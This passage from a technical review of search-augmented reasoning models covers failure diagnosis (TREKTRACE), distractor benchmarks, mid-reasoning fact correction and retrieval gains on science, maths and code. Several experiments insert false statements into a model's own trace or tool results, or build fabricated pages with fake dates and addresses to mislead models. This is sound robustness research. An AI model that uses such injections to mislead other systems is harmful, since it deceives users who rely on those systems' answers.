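The cue helped most after unrelated reasoning in the model's own voice and much less after Wikipedia text, which models usually recognised as foreign without help. Voice may matter, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because the false fact was also in the first person, with openings such as "I know that", and there the cue added almost nothing because the models mostly recovered anyway. Unlike the false fact, the unrelated reasoning gives the model a new task, beginning with words like "Okay, so I need to". The change of task may be what derails the model, with the voice only making the change easier to miss.

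Other experiments suggest that marking text as a source does not make a model check it, and that a label can increase a model's trust in a text as well as reduce it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models criticised an impossible statistic every time they saw it alone and were asked to review it. When the same statistic appeared among several sources in a larger task, they questioned it far less often, and when they did, they usually still endorsed the source. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed a wrong answer to a source and varied the source's stated reliability. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, a Gemma model's susceptibility to the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, and a Claude model's from 2.6% to 20.3%. A GPT and a Qwen model hardly changed.

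Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested Claude Opus 5 on an artificial task in which the model had to give an item's colour code or abstain. A false code in a tool result misled the model in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. The same false code in one of the model's own earlier messages never misled it in 46 trials. The voice explanation predicts the reverse. When the prompt announced two records in advance, a false code misled the model in 60 of 60 trials in plain text and 57 of 60 in a tool result. The model seems to have relied on whatever it understood to be the material for the task. A false code still misled it in 15 of 24 trials when the record was labelled "unchecked".

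In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that could verify the code. The model used it in all 144 trials and never gave a false code. The codes were arbitrary, so the model could not check them without the tool. In the Northern Ireland example, the model could check the passage against its memory, and in the logic problems it could work out the answer again. A simpler explanation of all these results is that a model corrects false text when it can check it independently, whichever voice the text is in.

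*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the label. The researchers showed models the same proposed answer with different stated authors. The models rated it 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own, but they corrected every wrong answer under both labels, which left no room for the label to affect correction. The proposed answers were also outside the reasoning trace.

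An experiment could isolate the effect of voice by stopping a model at the same point in its own trace and inserting the same false statement, either introduced by "I remember that" or quoted from a named page between source markers. It would include questions that the model can answer unaided and questions that it cannot, and would repeat the comparison with the text in the prompt. All versions would need the same instruction, since the instruction alone accounted for much of the gain from Passage Injection.

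If marking the text as a quotation prompts the model to check it, the model should adopt false statements less often when they are quoted than when they are written in the first person, even on questions it cannot answer unaided. If adoption depends instead on whether the model can check the statement independently, the wording should make little difference, and the model should adopt most false statements on questions it cannot answer. Detecting a fall in adoption from 55% to 45% with the usual 80% power would take about 390 questions in each group. A third set of insertions, with irrelevant text that either does or does not announce a new task, would separate the effect of voice from that of changing the subject.

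## Finding the step that failed and repairing it

A wrong answer alone does not show which step failed. The model may have searched for the wrong thing, the search engine may have missed the right page, or the model may have had the right page and still answered incorrectly. The cause matters because a better search engine does not help a model that already has the evidence and picks another answer.

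### The TREKTRACE tests

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) introduced TREKTRACE, a program that separates these causes by rerunning the model under controlled conditions. It needs the question, the correct answer, the "gold" pages that support that answer, and a log of the model's queries and search results, but not access to the model's internals.

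People first set aside the cases in which the reference answer is out of date or the automatic grader rejected a correct answer. The tests then run in this order:

1. The program looks for the gold pages' web addresses in the search log. If they are there, the search found the evidence.
2. If not, a language model acting as judge condenses the deciding evidence in the gold pages to a sentence or two. It then looks for the same facts in the pages that the search did return, since another site may have them too.
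3. If the facts are missing, a judge reads the queries. If they asked for the right thing, this is a retrieval failure, and the search engine is at fault. If they had the wrong name or date, or skipped a necessary step, it is a pre-retrieval failure, and the model is at fault.
4. The original model answers again from the gold pages alone. A wrong answer here is an interpretation failure, such as misreading a table.
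5. If that answer is right, the model tries once more with the gold pages mixed in with everything the search originally returned. A wrong answer now is a distraction failure.

If the search found the evidence and both reruns succeed, the program labels the original failure as random. Steps 4 and 5 run even when the search missed the evidence, so one failure can receive two labels.

In an invented example, a model is asked how many stops the Northmoor tram line had at the end of 2025. It answers 12, but the correct answer is 14 because two stops opened that June. Its only query, "Northmoor line stops 2023", returned a 2023 news report that gives 12 stops and a page that gives 31 for the city's whole tram network.

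| Test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Gold page in the log? | No, the operator's 2025 notice is missing |
| Same facts on another page? | No, neither page mentions the new stops |
| Did the query ask for the right thing? | No, it named the wrong year: pre-retrieval failure |
| Gold page alone | The model answers 14, so it can interpret the evidence |
| Gold page and the two original pages | The model answers 31: distraction failure |

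A developer who corrected only the year in the query might still get a wrong answer. If the query had included 2025 and returned the same two pages, the first label would have been a retrieval failure.

Two PhD students reviewed 94 diagnosed failures, and their labels agreed with the program's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

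where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. The few disagreements were mostly false retrieval failures, in which the judge had overlooked the same facts on another page. But the students were checking the program's labels with its evidence in front of them, which tends to raise agreement.

The score also does not show that a label names the true cause, because the program does each rerun only once. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, whatever documents it reads. It would fail the gold-only run half the time and fail the second run in half of the remaining cases. The program would report an interpretation or distraction failure three times out of four, although the documents made no difference. Repeating each rerun several times would reduce this error.

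### Where the best models failed

Hu and colleagues collected 144 questions whose answers change over time into a test called TREKBENCH-WILD. They come from three existing sets: FreshQA, InfoDeepSeek and SealQA, the hardest. Search helped all 13 models, but by very different amounts. The table gives accuracy for five of them at high reasoning effort:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
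| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3 | 17.4 |

They then diagnosed the failures of the two best models. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% involved a failure after retrieval (interpretation or distraction) and 27.8% involved an earlier one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some cases involved both. Most failures after retrieval were distraction, although interpretation failures became more common on the harder question sets.

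These shares come from few cases. The published percentages and significance tests together imply 18 diagnosed failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini:

| Failure | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only after retrieval | 13 | 20 |
| Only before or during retrieval | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 6 |

GPT-5.4 got 43 of the 144 questions wrong and Gemini got 51, so the diagnosis leaves out 25 wrong answers for each model. Most of these were probably due to faulty references or grading errors, in which case the accuracy figures understate how well the models did. In 76% of the annotation errors that Hu and colleagues examined, the answer had since changed, and in another 10% the gold page no longer supported the answer.

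Distraction was the main cause only with a good search tool. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search and 48.6% without any search, but only 41.0% with the search service Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. A developer with a weaker search engine may therefore still have a problem mainly with retrieval.

Finding nothing can also make a model give up a correct answer from memory. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, researchers let models search an index from which they had removed every page that supported the answers. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp without tools and 8.0% with the altered search.

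### Which distractors did the damage

Live search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues also built TREKBENCH-CTRL, which gives each of the 144 questions a fixed set of documents. Every set contains the gold pages and up to 20 distractors. For a question about who has won Album of the Year most often, the four kinds of distractor are:

- an outdated page, from before February 2024, on which Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied at four wins
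- an off-target page from 2026, on which Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists
- a republished page, which repeats the old tie under a 2026 date
- a fabricated page, which credits John Hanes with six wins

The republished and fabricated pages carry invented source addresses such as "totally-real-news.info". In one version of the test, the model sees the addresses of all the pages, and in another it sees none. Accuracy fell as the distractors became more varied:

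| Documents | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold pages only | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| With outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
| With all four kinds, addresses visible | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| With all four kinds, addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

Outdated pages alone lowered scores by only six or seven points, since a model can often get past them by choosing the newest page. The number of documents does not explain the larger losses, because each setting had about the same number, and in a separate test on the 64 SealQA questions, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well with 20 outdated pages as with five.

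Hu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on the date and source of evidence than on its content. When they swapped the dates of gold pages and outdated distractors, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. In the test with false pages, swapping the source addresses lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. But the prompt told the models to use the dates to find the latest value that still held. A model that followed this instruction would tend to choose a republished page with a forged date, so some of the loss comes from following the prompt.

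Hiding the addresses may also make some questions unanswerable, because readers then have little beyond the pages' content to tell a careful fabrication from the truth. Two people could identify the right answer to all 30 questions they checked, but the other 114 remain unchecked.

Hu and colleagues tried three remedies. Reranking kept the ten pages that scored best on relevance and date. Structured evidence had the model list the answer each page supports and then compare the answers. Filtering had the model choose which pages to keep and then answer from those. For GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B, reranking and structured evidence never scored more than 2.8 points higher than answering from all the pages, and they often scored lower.

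Filtering helped when there were false pages:

| Documents | GPT-5.4-mini, all pages → filtered | Qwen3.8-27B, all pages → filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 64.6 → 62.5 | 63.9 → 64.6 |
| Outdated and off-target | 55.6 → 52.8 | 61.8 → 58.3 |
| All four kinds, addresses visible | 43.1 → 57.6 | 43.1 → 59.0 |
| All four kinds, addresses hidden | 34.0 → 43.1 | 34.7 → 43.1 |

With addresses hidden, both models still scored about 27 points lower than with only the gold pages. The gain may also come from the prompt's wording, because the filtering prompt told the model to remove untrustworthy information and the ordinary prompt did not mention trust. GLM-4.7-Flash's filtering scores are unreliable, because two tables in the paper give 19.8% and 41.4% for the same setting. The model also got only one of the 64 SealQA questions right in that setting, which looks like a technical fault.

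### The dispute over noise

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) reports that a reasoning model scored as well with added noise as it did on the gold documents alone. Hu and colleagues contrast their findings with this result, but the two papers measured different things.

Zhang and colleagues gave models 18 documents, two of which contained the answer. The other 16 served as noise and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's exact match on two-hop MuSiQue questions from 40.5 to an average of 23.3. They report that the only reasoning model, Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on, held its score, and suggest that noise may prompt such a model to check its evidence more carefully. However, their appendix reports that this model also lost some accuracy on MuSiQue. Telling it which two documents to use raised its MuSiQue score by about three to five points, so it had been missing some of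 the evidence.

Most of the disagreement comes from the distractors. One MuSiQue question asks which county the racing driver Lloyd Dane was born in. According to one gold document, he came from Eldon, Missouri, and according to the other, Eldon is in Miller County. The published example of a distractor describes the Minsk Region of Belarus. A model has to find the right passages among such documents, but none of them gives a competing answer. The other test, NeoQA, uses invented news stories. Its distractors come from the same story as the question, so they are on topic, but the published examples do not contradict the gold documents.

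In contrast, Hu and colleagues chose or wrote every distractor to support a different answer. Together, the two papers suggest that irrelevant passages do little harm to a reasoning model, outdated ones with accurate dates do a little more, and conflicting ones do the most. Hu and colleagues report that NoisyBench's distractors, which Lee and colleagues screened so that they would not change the correct answer, lowered performance on SealQA by only about 1%, although they did far more damage on other tasks.

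The two papers also count differently. Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy over all questions, while TREKTRACE covers only failures. GPT-5.4's 16 failures after retrieval were most of its diagnosed failures but only 11% of the 144 questions. A model can therefore withstand noise on most questions even if noise causes most of its remaining errors.

Differences between the models probably matter less. The 8-billion-parameter model in the first paper is much weaker than GPT-5.4, so model strength alone would predict the opposite result. A direct test would give one reasoning model the same questions with irrelevant, outdated and conflicting passages of equal length.

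### Correcting facts as the model writes

TREKTRACE diagnoses a failure after the fact. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckRLM*, instead try to catch a false statement before the model builds on it. Their system works one paragraph at a time:

1. The reasoning model writes a paragraph and pauses.
2. A second model, the checker, reads the question and this paragraph and lists the factual claims that matter for the answer.
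3. The system searches once with each claim and once with the original question, and keeps the top three documents from each search.
4. The checker compares the paragraph with the documents. If a fact is wrong, it changes as few words as possible. If the facts are right or the documents are irrelevant, it returns the paragraph unchanged.
5. The reasoning model continues from the checked paragraph. The cycle runs at most ten times.

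Unlike the uncertainty triggers described earlier, this does not depend on the model doubting itself, so it can catch confident errors.

In the published example, the question is when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born. The model's output tentatively dates the film to the 1980s and names David Zucker as a possible director. The checker changes the year to 2002 and the director to Melanie Mayron. The model then gives the wrong birth date for Mayron, July 21, 1968. The checker changes it to October 20, 1952, and the final answer is correct.

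The example also shows a weakness in the second step. In the first paragraph, the checker listed one claim about the decade and one about the Zucker team's comedies, but not the guess that Zucker directed this film. The search that used the original question, rather than one of the claims, probably found the director.

When Xu and colleagues let the model finish before checking anything, the checker corrected the director's name to Mayron but had no document with Mayron's birth date. The model had written a birth date for Jim Abrahams, so the claims sent to the search engine were about him. The final answer was 1965. On a multi-hop question, the system has to correct the first fact before it can search for the second.

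The table gives F1 with QwQ-32B as the reasoning model and Llama-3.3-70B as the checker. Tokens and seconds are averages per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | SimpleQA | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 38.4 | 34.6 | 18.5 | 10.5 | 911 | 1.8 |
| Standard RAG | 52.7 | 46.4 | 19.3 | 31.4 | 1,684 | 4.0 |
| Search-o1 | 62.0 | 71.4 | 33.3 | 35.4 | 2,009 | 3.9 |
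| Check after the trace | 58.8 | 60.2 | 31.5 | 38.3 | 1,487 | 2.9 |
| CheckRLM | 66.3 | 73.4 | 39.6 | 40.0 | 1,364 | 3.3 |

Checking during reasoning beat checking afterwards by 13.2 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but by only 1.7 points on SimpleQA, whose questions need a single fact. This fits the explanation that early correction helps by keeping errors out of later steps.

CheckRLM's lead over Search-o1 depends on the checker, which has more than twice as many parameters as the reasoning model. With this checker, CheckRLM's average of F1 and exact match over five question sets was 45.4, compared with 41.5 for Search-o1. The average fell to 40.5 with a 14-billion-parameter checker and 39.8 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Xu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter checker on 5,311 pairs of good and bad outputs, which raised its average to 42.6. Some of CheckRLM's advantage therefore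 comes from using a large model to read the documents, which Search-o1 did not do.

However, the smaller checker was faster. Without the extra training, it reduced the time on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 2.0 seconds and the F1 to 65.5.

Xu and colleagues also tried adding a summary of the retrieved documents to each correction. This lowered F1 by 1.9 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.5 on SimpleQA and made almost no difference elsewhere. When the documents were irrelevant, the checker tended to add a sentence saying they contained nothing useful, and the reasoning model sometimes then treated the question as unanswerable and stopped. Search-o1's fixed sentence for an empty result could have the same effect.

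The traces were short, about 900 tokens without search. At ten checks per question, the system would leave most of a 12,000-token trace unchecked. The corrections are also not marked in the trace. The edited sentence reads "I think Melanie Mayron was born on October 20, 1952", as if the date came from the model's own weights. Unless the developer logs the retrieved documents, nobody can later tell which facts were retrieved.

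### Editing in place or restarting

The alternative is to let the model finish, find the first bad step, and restart from the last sound one. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) does this with a trained diagnosis model, which judges whether the evidence was sufficient, classifies the failure, and finds the earliest point where the run went wrong. It keeps the reasoning and documents from before that point and repairs the run from there. *Doctor-RAG* reports substantial accuracy gains on three multi-hop tests.

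To restart this way, a developer has to know which step failed and what type of failure it was. TREKTRACE identifies only the type. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) describes a benchmark that requires both. Its traces record the query and documents at every hop, so a run can resume from any earlier point. The benchmark creates failures deliberately, for example by removing the search results at one hop, so the correct diagnosis is known. A developer can use the same kind of log to rerun a real failure from a suspected step.

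Which approach generates fewer tokens depends on how often the model makes errors. Suppose a trace has ten paragraphs of 100 tokens each, and the third contains an error. CheckRLM's checker rewrites every paragraph, even the correct ones, so the reasoning model and the checker together generate about 2,000 tokens, plus the lists of claims. With a restart, the model generates 1,000 tokens, discards the last eight paragraphs and generates 800 more, plus the diagnosis, for a similar total. If the trace contained no errors, the restart method would generate only 1,000 tokens, while CheckRLM would still generate about 2,000.

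The restart method works only when the answer is known to be wrong, because Doctor-RAG repairs runs that have already failed. Users' questions do not come with reference answers, but CheckRLM does not need them.

A restart can also repair more kinds of error than CheckRLM's checker, which may correct facts but not change the structure of the reasoning. After a restart, the model can write a different query or change its approach. If the model in the tram example had counted the stops in the whole network, every number in its trace could be correct and the checker would have nothing to change.

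Conflicting documents, which caused most of the errors in Hu and colleagues' diagnosis, are a harder problem for CheckRLM. Xu and colleagues tested CheckRLM on questions whose answers mostly do not change, and the checker has no instructions for handling documents that disagree or for comparing their dates. If the model correctly wrote that the tram line had 14 stops but the search returned the 2023 report, the checker could change the number to 12.

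## Whether the accuracy gains hold in factual questions, science, mathematics and code

Most of the gains reported so far come from multi-hop questions about facts in Wikipedia. They may not carry over to physics problems or programming contests, where a missing fact is less often the obstacle.

In January 2025, Li and colleagues tested Search-o1 on science, mathematics, code and factual questions. They ran QwQ-32B-Preview in four ways: without search, with standard RAG, with searches during reasoning that inserted raw text, and with the same kind of search followed by refinement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the number of problems solved, calculated from the size of each test.

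| Test (problems) | No search | Standard RAG | Search, raw text | Search, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (198) | 58.1 (115) | 58.6 (116) | 61.6 (122) | 63.6 (126) |
| MATH-500 (500) | 83.2 (416) | 84.8 (424) | 85.0 (425) | 86.4 (432) |
| AMC 2023 (40) | 82.5 (33) | 82.5 (33) | 85.0 (34) | 85.0 (34) |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 53.3 (16) | 50.0 (15) | 56.7 (17) | 56.7 (17) |
| LiveCodeBench (112) | 33.0 (37) | 24.1 (27) | 26.8 (30) | 33.0 (37) |

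Accuracy rose most in science, with 11 more correct answers on GPQA. In mathematics, compared with the model without search, the full system solved 16 more MATH-500 problems, though standard RAG already solved eight more. The full system solved only one more problem on AIME and one more on AMC, an easier school contest.

Retrieval did not improve results on code, and unrefined text seems to have made them worse. The model solved 37 problems without search, 27 with standard RAG and 30 with raw search. At least half of each drop came from medium-difficulty problems, where it solved 11 without search, 6 with standard RAG and 7 with raw search. Refining the retrieved text brought the total back to 37. A contest problem states everything the solver needs, so a retrieved page is more likely to describe a similar problem with a different solution than to supply missing information.

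Averaged over the five tests, the full system scored 64.9 and the model without search 62.0. Li and colleagues report average gains of 4.7% over raw search and 3.1% over no search, but they swapped the two figures. The table gives a relative gain of 4.7% (2.9 percentage points) over no search and about 3% (1.9 points) over raw search. Standard RAG, which searches once at the start, averaged 60.0, lower than the model without search, mainly because of its results on code.

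### Chance, fallback answers and leaked solutions

With tests this small, some of these differences could be luck. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies on $n$ questions, the standard error of their difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.581 \times 0.419 + 0.636 \times 0.364}{198}} \approx 0.049.$$

The GPQA gain of 5.6 points is only slightly larger than one standard error (4.9 points). The MATH-500 gain is 3.2 points with a standard error of 2.3, and the AIME gain is 3.3 points with a standard error of 13.

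This formula assumes that the two runs answered different questions. They answered the same ones, so a better test compares how many answers search corrected with how many it made wrong. If search corrected 18 GPQA answers and made 7 wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If it corrected 30 and made 19 wrong, the net gain would still be 11, but that probability would be about 15%. Li and colleagues do not publish these counts.

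The gain in science is probably real. The stronger evidence is Search-o1's results on the extended GPQA set, which has 546 questions, including the 198 above. Accuracy was 51.8% without search, 54.6% with standard RAG and 57.9% with Search-o1. Search-o1 got 33 more answers right than the model without search, a gain of 6.0 points with a standard error of 3.0, and accuracy rose in all three sciences.

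They also compare these scores with those of human experts and conclude that Search-o1 does better overall, but the experts' overall scores include questions outside their own fields. Within their own fields, physicists scored 57.9% to Search-o1's 68.7%, biologists scored 68.9% to its 69.5%, and chemists scored 72.6% to its 40.7%.

Li and colleagues may have raised the scores with search by using the answer from the run without search whenever a run with retrieval ended without a final answer. A trace that searched until it reached the token limit could therefore still count as correct, while the model without search had no second attempt. They do not report how often they substituted an answer this way.

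The experiment also searched the open web. MATH is a public dataset, and the solutions to AIME 2024 were online well before the experiment. In describing their set-up, Li and colleagues do not mention filtering out pages that contain the answers. Wu and colleagues later found such pages to be common in unrestricted Google results.

### Facts a model knows and facts it does not

On factual questions, the benefit of searching during reasoning is much clearer, but only when the question needs several facts. These are Li and colleagues' average exact-match scores with QwQ on two single-hop sets (Natural Questions and TriviaQA) and four multi-hop sets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle):

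| Set-up | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| Standard RAG | 47.6 | 33.9 |
| Search, raw text | 47.8 | 41.8 |
| Search, refined text | 48.7 | 44.0 |

On single-hop questions, raw search during reasoning scored 0.2 points higher than standard RAG, because the question already contains the words needed to find the answer. On multi-hop questions, it scored about eight points higher on average. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where exact match rose from 35.6 to 58.4. HotpotQA rose from 34.2 to 43.0 and MuSiQue from 10.6 to 13.6, while Bamboogle fell from 55.2 to 52.0.

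With raw search, long reasoning gave no advantage on the multi-hop sets. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model the same size as QwQ, averaged 41.9, within a tenth of a point of QwQ's score. On GPQA, however, QwQ scored 61.6 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0.

A larger model can also make up for a lack of search. Llama-3.3-70B, which has about twice as many parameters as QwQ, averaged 52.4 on the single-hop sets without retrieval, higher than QwQ scored in any set-up. On the multi-hop sets it averaged 38.3, well above QwQ without search but below Search-o1.

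A model's training cannot include facts that appeared after it ended. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts and 200 about news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training had ended. Every question included the option "not enough information", which counted as wrong. On the well-known facts, all five models scored between 98.5% and 99.5% without search, so search could hardly improve their scores.

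On the news questions, search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 37% to 83% and Grok 4 Fast's from 24% to 83%. Both models searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small's accuracy rose only from 39% to 42% because it searched on just 39 of 191 questions, 38 of which it answered correctly.

The scores without search are surprisingly high for events the models had never read about. When GPT-5 mini answered instead of abstaining, it was right 72% of the time, so it must have been able to infer many answers from the wording and the options. With open-ended questions, the gap between scores with and without search would probably be wider.

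For reference data that is obscure but not new, the gain from search can depend heavily on the model. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on the international rules for shipping hazardous cargo, including looking up entries in the code's list of dangerous goods. On this task, web search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 32.2% to 81.9%, close to what large models scored without search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 points, and searching made each run 538 times as expensive.

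Search can make a well-informed model worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked four models for numerical estimates on subjects such as health and personality, with and without web search. The estimates with search were better in only 39.8% of the matched comparisons. Claude Sonnet's median error rose by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four at the low reasoning effort used, cut its median error from 5.5 to 2.6, but this could be chance because there were only 32 comparisons. Search probably hurts when a model has a good general sense of a quantity and replaces it with a specific figure from a web page that measures something slightly different.

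### When the tool is there but the model does not use it

*TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same questions with and without tools. It used 500 questions from each of six datasets, choosing the ones a small model had found hardest when a dataset had more than 500. Tools raised average accuracy by 25.9 points on SimpleQA, whose questions need one fact, but by only 4.1 points on HotpotQA.

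This experiment and Search-o1's use different baselines, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though the patterns look opposite. Search-o1's multi-hop advantage is over standard RAG, while Li, Song and colleagues compare models with and without tools. Their models also made only about one search per question on HotpotQA, too few to find one fact and then use it to look for the next.

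On SQuAD v2, which includes questions with no answer, tools lowered accuracy by 7.4 points on average. Li, Song and colleagues suggest that the extra passages made it harder for the models to judge whether a question had an answer. Xie and colleagues found a similar effect in their test of over-searching.

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell with tools, from 46.2% to 40.4% on SimpleQA and from 55.4% to 46.2% on HotpotQA. Retrieved text cannot be the main reason, because the model made only about 24 searches in 3,000 questions across the six datasets (0.008 per question) but got 75 fewer answers right on SimpleQA and HotpotQA alone. The prompt that describes the tools may have changed how it answered, or the two runs may differ by chance. A difference between runs with and without a search tool is therefore not always an effect of search.

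Accuracy also fell slightly on grade-school problems and MATH and barely changed on Omni-MATH, a harder olympiad-level set. On those problems, the models used the code tool almost exclusively and made fewer than one search per 100 questions, so the results don't show whether retrieval affects accuracy in mathematics.

### One lookup in a factorisation

*Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (Shakya, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) directly tested retrieval in mathematics. It used Llama-3.1-8B, a small instruction-tuned model without long reasoning, with output limited to 1,024 tokens. In one version, the model could pause to search a collection of solved mathematics problems, and the system reduced the results to one general rule and inserted it.

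One of their problems asks for the complete factorisation of $x^8 + 3x^4 - 4$ into polynomials with integer coefficients, and then for the sum of the factors' values at $x = 1$. Without search, the model found

$$x^8 + 3x^4 - 4 = (x^4 + 4)(x^2 + 1)(x + 1)(x - 1),$$

assumed that $x^4 + 4$ could not be factored further, and answered $5 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 9$. With the search tool, it reached the same point and asked whether $x^4 + 4$ factors. The search returned an identity named after the mathematician Sophie Germain:

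$$x^4 + 4 = (x^2 + 2)^2 - (2x)^2 = (x^2 + 2x + 2)(x^2 - 2x + 2).$$

At $x = 1$ the two new factors are 5 and 1, so the sum is $5 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 10$, which is correct. The model's query, "factor x^4 + 4 over integers (Sophie Germain)", already named the identity it needed, and the lookup supplied the exact form. The decisive step was questioning whether $x^4 + 4$ was irreducible.

In another example, search led the model to a wrong answer. A saleswoman sells a third of her vacuum cleaners at one house, two more at the next and half of what is left at the last, and has five left. Without search, the model set up the equation and correctly answered that she started with 18. With search, it retrieved a general rule of thumb in the middle of a sound solution and answered 12.

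### Whether not searching predicts success

Over all 500 problems in MATH-500, accuracy was 44.2% without search, 42.4% with a single search at the start and 50.6% when the model chose when to search. But retrieval cannot explain the gain. Shakya and colleagues list how many problems the model solved with and without the search tool, separated by whether it actually searched:

| When the tool was available, the model | Problems | Solved without the tool | Solved with the tool |
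|---|---|---|---|
| searched | 194 | 57 | 57 |
| did not search | 306 | 164 | 195 |

On the problems where the model searched, the tool corrected 25 wrong answers and made 25 correct answers wrong. The whole gain came from problems on which the model never read retrieved text. (The counts add up to 252 correct answers, one fewer than 50.6% implies.) The gain on GSM8K, from 82.1% to 83.2%, also came entirely from problems on which the model did not search. It solved 23 more of those and eight fewer of the 92 on which it searched.

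Shakya and colleagues conclude that the decision not to search is a sign of competence, because the model with the search tool solved 63.7% of the problems it didn't search on, while the model without the tool solved 44.2% of all problems. But the comparison is uneven, because the problems left unsearched were easier than the full set. The share of MATH-500 problems that the model searched on rose from 14.0% at level 1, the easiest, to 60.4% at level 5, the hardest.

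The published rates imply that the unsearched problems comprised 37 at level 1, 71 at level 2, 70 at level 3, 75 at level 4 and 53 at level 5. With the accuracy of the model without the tool at each level, the expected score on such a mixture is

$$\frac{37(72.1) + 71(60.0) + 70(52.4) + 75(38.3) + 53(23.9)}{306} \approx 48.1.$$

Difficulty level therefore explains only about four of the 19.5 points. The table shows that the model without the tool actually solved 164 of these 306 problems, or 53.6%. The difference between 48.1% and 53.6% means that the model tended to skip the search on the easier problems within each level, which explains another 5.5 points. Together, these two kinds of selection account for nearly half of the lead.

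The remaining ten points are a real improvement on the same problems by the same model. No retrieved text was involved, so the most likely explanation is the prompt. It offered a search tool and told the model to use it when needed, which may have made the model work more carefully even when it did not search. In one published case, a shop sells every second glass at 60% of the price. The model without the tool applied the discount to all but the first of 16 glasses, while the model with the tool priced them correctly in pairs without searching.

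The gain could also be inflated by the choice of set-up. The researchers tried two document collections and more than one way of inserting results, and the counts above come from the version that scored best on the same test.

The tie on the searched problems may understate how much search helped. The model probably searched when its attempt was going badly, so without the search it might have solved fewer than 57 of them. A run with the same prompt and a search tool that always returns nothing would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the retrieved text. Still, retrieval did not help much on the hardest problems. At level 5, where the model searched most, it solved 29 with the tool and 32 without.

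### Sums with missing premises

Mathematics problems can require retrieval when the question leaves out the numbers. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates the premises of GSM8K word problems from their questions and stores each premise as its own document in a single database. The model sees only the question and has to search more than 32,000 documents for the premises. For example, a problem about a bookshelf with 20 books at the top and 40 at the bottom is changed to ask how many books a named person's shelf holds, and the two numbers are in different documents.

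The arithmetic is trivial, and the stories are invented, so the model has no facts to recall. Even so, the best models often failed:

| Model | Correct | Tasks where it found every document | Searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5% | 53% | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 52% | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 42% | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 25% | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4% | 8% | 0.9 |

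GPT-5 scored about 33 points lower when it had to search for documents than when all of them were in its prompt. Models that searched more tended to do better, but when Zhu and colleagues made three weaker open models keep searching whenever they tried to stop, their accuracy barely rose. The stronger models differed in that they returned to an earlier line of search after leaving it. A tool that encouraged such returns raised accuracy for most of the models tested.

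Every model answered some tasks correctly without having every document. For o3 this happened in at least 15% of tasks, either because it guessed a missing number or because it did not need it. The scores come from samples of 100 tasks. Every model failed the same 12% of tasks, so part of the shortfall may come from documents that are nearly impossible to find.

### Leading models with and without search

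By 2026, the best models had little left to gain on the tests where Search-o1 had made its gains. In January 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview already scored 73.3% on GPQA without search, nearly ten points more than QwQ scored with search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists 96.0% on GPQA for GPT-6 Astra and between 92.6% and 95.3% for five other recent models. A model that scores 96.0% answers 190 of the 198 questions correctly, so it can gain at most eight more, fewer than the 11 that Search-o1 gained.

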